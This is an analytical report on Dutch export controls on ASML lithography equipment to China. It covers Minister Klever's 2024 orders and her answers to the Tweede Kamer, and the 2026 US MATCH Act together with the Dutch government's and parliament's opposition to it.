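Klever announced the order in the Staatscourant and does not seem to have written to the Kamer that day. When she answered MPs' questions a month later, she referred them to Schreinemacher's letter of March 2023 and to the Staatscourant. She would almost certainly have cited a letter from September if there had been one. The first letter to mention the extension appears to be the one the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken sent with the annual report on 5 November. That letter discusses the extension in two sentences.

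MPs therefore depended on the press and the gazette. Two VVD members submitted questions about the Bloomberg report on 4 September, after Klever had signed the order but before it was made public. According to the explanatory note, the government had involved the industry in preparing the change. A minister has good reason not to announce a licence requirement in advance, because buyers could rush to get their machines out first, but that does not justify leaving the Kamer without a letter on the day of publication.

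### The answers of 4 October

Three groups of MPs sent questions in September, and Klever answered all of them on 4 October, later than the usual three weeks. The VVD asked whether the government wanted to limit ASML's exports to China. Klever said no in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024), explaining that the measure controlled exports rather than limiting them, since it required a licence and did not ban them. She made this distinction several times in that set of answers.

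Her description was reasonable for the 1970i and 1980i, because exports to the most sensitive Chinese factories already needed an American licence and the order mainly changed who decided. It is less convincing as a general description of the policy, because a government requires licences so that it can refuse some of them. Klever wrote to the Kamer in November that a licence requirement lets the Netherlands refuse an export if it suspects undesired end use.

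The VVD also asked how many licences for parts of chip machines in China were in force and how many would expire that year. Klever replied that the cabinet did not comment on individual licences to specific destinations, although the MPs had asked for totals. Van Leeuwen had given at least a rough total in February.

When the VVD and Volt asked what the controls would cost ASML, Klever left it to the company to explain the effects. Volt's leader, Laurens Dassen, then asked about the competitive position of the Netherlands and the EU. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024), Klever wrote that security interests were decisive, although the government was also attentive to business interests such as a level playing field. She had not investigated the precise implications of granting or refusing individual licences, and these played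 no role in the decisions. This seems hard to reconcile with the cabinet's third strategic goal, preserving Dutch technological leadership. If refusing a licence could weaken that leadership, the minister would need some idea of the damage to weigh it.

Dassen's most technical question was about American etching equipment, which removes material from the wafer. He argued that Chinese companies could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only in combination with this equipment, and that the US had let its own companies keep selling it to China until October 2022. Klever said she shared her partners' concerns and wanted a level playing field, but did not address his account. He also asked whether withholding lithography machines would push China to develop its own, which would leave Europe with less bargaining power. Klever replied that she "took note" of his view.

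GroenLinks-PvdA asked about a report that Beijing was threatening to shut ASML out of the Chinese market. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen* (2024), Klever would not say whether China had made such a threat or speculate about what it would mean for ASML.

### Spare parts and servicing

Bloomberg's report had also suggested that the Dutch government might not renew ASML's licences to supply spare parts for machines already in China. This could matter more than the ban on new sales, because a lithography machine needs regular maintenance to keep working. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, had been discussing the servicing of key components with allies, according to a Reuters report cited by the market research firm TrendForce. Members of the US Congress later proposed a ban on servicing.

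On 10 September 2024 the foreign ministry clarified that ASML needed a licence for spare parts and software updates for all controlled machines, now including the 1970i and 1980i. It indicated that it planned no further restrictions on servicing, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024).

Dassen asked the next day whether the government was considering letting the licences lapse, and why. Klever explained that the licence requirement had covered parts, software and technology for the newer machines since September 2023, and now also covered those for the older ones. She added that requiring a licence did not mean the government would stop granting them. Her description of the law was correct, but it did not answer Dassen's question, on which the ministry had been clearer with Reuters.

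### Ten refusals on grounds of confidentiality

Counting only the answers in which Klever gave confidentiality as a reason, the four sets she sent in October and December 2024 look like this:

| Questions from | Sent | Answered | Questions | Answers citing confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VVD | 4 September | 4 October | 14 | None |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 6 September | 4 October | 8 | 2, covering 4 questions |
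| Volt | 11 September | 4 October | 15 | 5 |
| Volt | 22 November | 18 December | 12 | 3 |

That makes ten answers, covering twelve of the 49 questions. All twelve concerned contact with other governments or the European Commission. The VVD got no more detail when it asked what role the US had played. Klever wrote only that the Netherlands had intensive contacts with countries inside and outside the EU.

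There are good reasons for this secrecy. Foreign officials will say less to a minister who repeats their words in parliament, and revealing what the government asked for in one negotiation makes the next one harder. Licence figures are sensitive for a different reason, because so few Dutch companies make this equipment that a total for China could reveal ASML's business with particular customers.

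But confidentiality protects what the governments said to each other, and some MPs asked for much less. Dassen wanted to know when Dutch and American officials had been in contact about spare parts, and which EU countries the cabinet had consulted. Klever answered both questions by saying she could not discuss the content of the talks, though a list of dates or countries would have revealed little of it. She also did not offer MPs a confidential briefing in any of these answers, although Schreinemacher had offered one in 2022. Without one, MPs could not judge her claim that the Netherlands makes its own decisions, the subject of most of their questions.

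### The US House committee's questions to ASML

In November 2024 the US House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to ASML and four other large makers of chip equipment to ask how much of their equipment was going to China and what it contributed to the Chinese chip industry. Dassen asked the Dutch government what it thought of this.

In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister president* (2024), Klever replied on 18 December that members of the US House, like other parliamentarians, were free to question private companies, and that ASML could decide how to answer. She confirmed contact with the American authorities but would not say what it was about. American politicians were thus asking ASML directly for the kind of information that Dutch MPs could not get from their minister. The Kamer can also write to companies, but MPs had so far mostly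 asked the government.

Dassen also asked about the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law that lets the EU respond with measures such as tariffs when another country uses economic pressure to force a policy change. Klever saw no reason to use it, because the Netherlands took its own measures based on its own security concerns. Schreinemacher had rejected the idea in 2023, after the US imposed a rule on ASML without Dutch agreement. Klever's reason fits the Dutch order of 2024 better than it fits that American rule. She acknowledged that the Dutch and American controls had economic side effects. When asked what she was preparing for possible new American restrictions, she named no specific measure.

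In an answer about Russia, she promised to inform the Kamer when changes to the rules were at issue. She did not say whether she would do so before or after publication.

### Sensitive technologies and measuring equipment

Klever did write to the Kamer about her October 2024 order, which covered other sensitive technologies and not the 1970i and 1980i. Her letter of 18 October, *Nationale Veiligheid* (Klever, 2024), set out the legal basis but did not list the products, which MPs had to look up in the Staatscourant. She wrote that the government had told the companies about the scope and possible effects beforehand. Still, MPs had the letter well before the order took effect, so her silence in September looks more like a choice than her usual practice.

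Klever extended the chip equipment order again four weeks after her December answers. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), published on 15 January and in force from 1 April 2025, added equipment that finds very small defects on wafers or measures how well the layers line up. The Dutch government described the extension in an English announcement, *Klever* (2025), as covering a very limited number of technologies. Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment* named ASML and ASMI among the companies affected.

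The list also has two entries that concern machines already in use: software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks, and equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by at least one per cent. The second entry means that ASML needs a licence even for a modest upgrade at a Chinese factory. Unlike September's, the explanatory note contains no forecast of licence applications. But companies had eleven weeks to prepare before the rules took effect, and MPs had the same time to ask questions.

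Since 15 November 2025, the NXT:2000i and later models have been on the EU's control list, along with all the products in the October 2024 order. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) kept the 1970i and 1980i on the Dutch list.

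## The MATCH Act and the Kamer's letter to the US Congress

Klever left office in 2025. By the middle of that year, State Secretary Hanneke Boerma was responsible for trade, and Sjoerdsma of D66 became minister early in 2026. As an MP in 2022, he had questioned the cabinet about restricting exports of chip technology to China. As minister, he was responsible for that policy, and within months he faced an American bill that would leave a Dutch minister very little say over it.

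### What the bill would require of the Netherlands

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, in the US House on 2 April 2026. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials must give Congress a list of the equipment and factories they want to control. They must also start talks at once with every allied country that makes such equipment.

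After 150 days, the officials must either certify that all these countries have matched the American controls or name those that have not. The US government must then impose its own controls on equipment from the named countries. It can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps to comply. The law would expire after five years.

The legal basis is the one the US used in its 2023 rule on ASML's older machines, under which a single American part is enough. But the bill goes much further than that rule, and further than Dutch policy:

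| Subject | Dutch controls | US House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines covered | Overlay error of 2.40 nanometres or less | All, whatever their overlay error |
| Destinations | Every country outside the EU | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and others the US may designate |
| Licence decisions | Case by case | Refusal, except for existing factories that foreign companies own |
| Servicing | Licence needed for parts, software and technology | Refusal, with largely the same exception |

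The bill would end most case-by-case decisions, because it calls for allies to adopt a "licensing policy of denial". If the Netherlands complied, its minister could no longer tell the Kamer, as Klever did in 2024, that the Dutch measures controlled exports without limiting them. The 2023 rule freed ASML from the American requirement for a machine if the Netherlands put that machine on its own list, but the bill would also require the Netherlands to refuse the licences. If the Netherlands later relaxed that policy, American officials would have to restore their own controls within 60 days of establishing the change.

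The Kamer would probably not get a vote on whether to comply. The minister can refuse licences under the existing rules and can add the remaining immersion machines to the Dutch list by ministerial order. Klever's order of September 2024 took effect five days after she signed it, so 150 days would give the government plenty of time.

The bill would require an annual report to two congressional committees on the controls each ally has imposed and on American talks with those allies. This would give members of Congress more information than Dutch MPs have received. In 2024, for example, Klever would not tell the Kamer when Dutch and American officials had discussed spare parts.

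The Republican Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version on 13 April with three colleagues, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same 150-day deadline but puts more weight on diplomacy. It calls an agreement with allies, supported by positive incentives, the "best and most sustainable path". Before the US can act alone against a country, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially harm American security. This would give the Netherlands somewhat better protection, though American officials would decide when diplomacy had failed.

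### The security argument and the NXT:1965i

The sponsors argue at the start of both bills that artificial intelligence is changing the military balance, that the US and its allies lead in equipment for making advanced chips, and that adversaries are exploiting gaps in the controls. They name Huawei, SMIC and the memory chip makers CXMT and YMTC among the companies trying to make such chips, and describe these companies as crucial to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Baumgartner said the US could not "leave open back doors" to the tools China needs, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

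The sponsors also want a "level global playing field". CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains that gaps in allied controls put American chip equipment makers at a disadvantage when China can buy from suppliers elsewhere. MPs such as Koekkoek had suspected an economic motive since 2022, and Schreinemacher told them in 2023 that nothing in her talks pointed to one. The bill gives some support to the MPs' suspicion, although it presents fair competition as one aim alongside security, as Dutch ministers have also done.

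John Moolenaar, who co-sponsored the MATCH Act, chairs the US House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. On 20 April he wrote to Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, that ASML planned to start shipping the NXT:1965i to China as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. He called it a discontinued immersion machine that ASML was reviving to get around the Dutch controls. He expected it to reach factories that support Huawei's production of AI chips, and named CXMT as an intended customer.

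Moolenaar wanted the Netherlands to treat the 1965i at least as strictly as the more capable 1980i. If the Dutch did not, he wanted the US to act alone by removing the upper limit on overlay error from its own rule. The US rule and Klever's order both set that limit at 2.40 nanometres, and the 1965i presumably falls outside both because its overlay error is slightly higher.

Moolenaar's charge of circumvention is legally weak, because a company may sell what a government has chosen not to control. His argument about what the machine can do is stronger. ASML's product page, which he quoted, describes a version of it as designed for volume production of chips at "sub 20 nm nodes". Schreinemacher had made much the same argument about DUV machines to the Kamer in 2022. Moolenaar's evidence for the planned shipments, however, was a January news report about an analyst's predictions. The MATCH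 Act would cover every immersion machine, whatever its overlay.

### What ASML could lose

China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *Kabinet wijst Amerikaanse MATCH Act over ASML-export af* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. That share was worth nearly €11 billion. The company expects the share to be about 20 per cent in 2026, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The share can fall faster than sales to China because demand for AI chips is driving up ASML's revenue elsewhere. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

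A ban on servicing could hurt ASML more than a ban on new machines. The House bill defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, remote help, software updates, training and troubleshooting. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief and not the Volt MP of the same surname, estimated that a complete ban would reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating profit by 16 to 17 per cent. If he measured this against 2026 revenue, the loss would equal nearly three quarters of ASML's expected revenue from China. His figure therefore probably includes lost sales of new machines that customers would not buy without maintenance.

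IO+ also reported that CXMT and YMTC had stockpiled enough DUV machines to expand for three years, which would weaken the effect of a ban on new sales. But it expected output at Chinese factories to decline within 12 to 18 months if the servicing ban cut off ASML's maintenance.

### Talks in Washington and Pax Silica

Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June 2026 to argue against the bill. He met Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. Days earlier, Lutnick had alleged that an advanced ASML machine had reached China, which the company denied.

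After the talks, Sjoerdsma said export control works best when countries cooperate "out of conviction", not when one imposes its policy on another. Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma hekelt plannen VS voor nieuwe exportbeperkingen ASML* (2026) quoted him as saying that the matter went to the core of the Dutch economy and that "we decide on that ourselves". NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that he told the broadcaster NOS that the existing cooperation with the US did not rely on coercion. That claim is hard to reconcile with the October 2023 rule, which the US imposed after its own security analysis had differed from the Dutch one.

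On 23 June, during the same visit, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce dependence on China. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were already members. The Netherlands had attended the launch in December 2025 but did not sign then, because the government wanted to join together with its European partners. The European Commission signed the same day as the Netherlands.

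According to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the cabinet joined when it did because it hoped to show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. Joining a voluntary agreement also fitted Sjoerdsma's argument for voluntary cooperation. But it did not persuade the sponsors to drop the bill. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026), an article on the Republican senator's website, reported that the MATCH Act would go into an amendment to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

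In November the Dutch foreign ministry formally rejected the bill in a statement to the news site POLITICO, calling the provisions that reach beyond American territory unacceptable. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, the objection was about how partners should treat each other. The ministry also insisted that export control decisions must remain national.

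According to IO+, the government feared the law could speed up the growth of China's own chip industry and harm European industry. Volt MP Laurens Dassen had made a similar argument to Klever about the Dutch controls in 2024. The risk exists whichever government refuses the machines, but a complete ban gives China a stronger reason to replace ASML than selective refusals do.

### The budget debate of 26 November

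When the Kamer debated his budget on 26 November, Sjoerdsma told MPs that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". According to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026), he called the issue a matter of national interest and said the bill would also have major consequences for the rest of the EU. The cabinet was therefore working closely with Brussels.

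Sjoerdsma also warned that ASML might no longer be able to do business in China at all. The House bill as introduced does not go quite that far, because it exempts most existing foreign-owned factories in China. He was not certain the bill would pass, but said the cabinet was preparing for it.

Sjoerdsma told MPs more about American pressure in this debate than Schreinemacher or Klever had usually been willing to say. He had less reason for secrecy, because the American demands were in a published bill and the cabinet wanted Washington to hear its objections. He was not as open about individual cases, which he had declined to discuss in June.

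Klever's reason in 2024 for not using the EU's anti-coercion instrument was that the Netherlands acted on its own security concerns. The MATCH Act also weakens that reason, because it threatens allies with American controls to change their policy. Sjoerdsma himself spoke of coercion.

Michiel Hoogeveen of JA21 tabled a motion calling on the US Congress not to adopt the MATCH Act "in this form". According to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026), MPs from D66, VVD, CDA, SGP, Volt, PRO, ChristenUnie and the Socialist Party also signed it. Raymond de Roon of the PVV, Klever's party, was the only MP present who did not sign. By 3 December, the Kamer had adopted the motion with a broad majority.

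In the motion, the MPs wrote that the Netherlands and the US share security concerns about sensitive chip technology, and that the bill "in this form" is unacceptable and serves neither country. That wording leaves room for a milder law. The MPs objected to both the ban on servicing and the limits on exports.

They also described Dutch export policy as very strict. Ministers had repeatedly declined to tell the Kamer how many licences for chip equipment they granted or refused, so most MPs could not check whether this was true, though it may well be.

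Such broad support was easier to get than in November 2022, when the four governing parties rejected Van der Lee's motion to set Schreinemacher a deadline. Hoogeveen's motion was addressed to Congress and put no pressure on the minister, who had promised in the same debate to do everything he could to stop the bill.

### The letter to Congress

The Kamer's trade committee then wrote to Congress, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported on 3 December. The committee begins with the long history of good relations between the two countries, and writes that Europe and the US depend on each other most visibly in semiconductors. It warns that the bill replaces partnership with coercion. Sjoerdsma had said something similar in June.

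The committee also argues that the US risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This is probably its best argument for an American reader, because it appeals to the sponsors' own aim, but it is also the hardest to prove. The sponsors expect China to fall behind without ASML's machines and maintenance, while the Dutch government fears that China will build its own chip industry faster. Both could happen, one after the other.

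Parliaments rarely write to each other like this, because governments normally conduct foreign relations. A Dutch committee would usually question its own minister, who would then talk to the American government. But the decision on the MATCH Act lay with Congress, and the Kamer and the cabinet agreed about it, so the letter supported the government's lobbying. American politicians had already bypassed the Dutch government in 2024, when the select committee wrote directly to ASML.

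Prime Minister Rob Jetten meanwhile sought European support. At a meeting with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, he called the American restrictions "extremely unwise", The Hague Insider reported.

### The bill in December 2026

The MATCH Act has support from both parties in Congress. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors in the US House, where the foreign affairs committee approved the bill on 22 April. Supporters could avoid a separate vote on it by attaching it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips. Three conservative groups nevertheless asked House leaders to keep all three measures in the final defence bill.

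Tim Scott, chair of the Senate banking committee, first backed the chip bills on 3 December, the day the Dutch press reported the Kamer's letter, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills' supporters needed, and that the 150-day deadline remained.

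Faisal, writing for the small technology site Paktechstan, also reported that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. The April bills already required a licence, but with a standing policy of refusing it. The change would help ASML only if negotiators had removed that policy and American officials then granted the licences. Even then, the US government would decide whether Dutch engineers could repair Dutch machines in China, which is what the cabinet objects to.

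*Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reported on 7 December that Sjoerdsma would cut short a visit to Qatar for two days of talks in Washington. JP Morgan had just lowered its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because of the bill. Congress was due to vote later that month.
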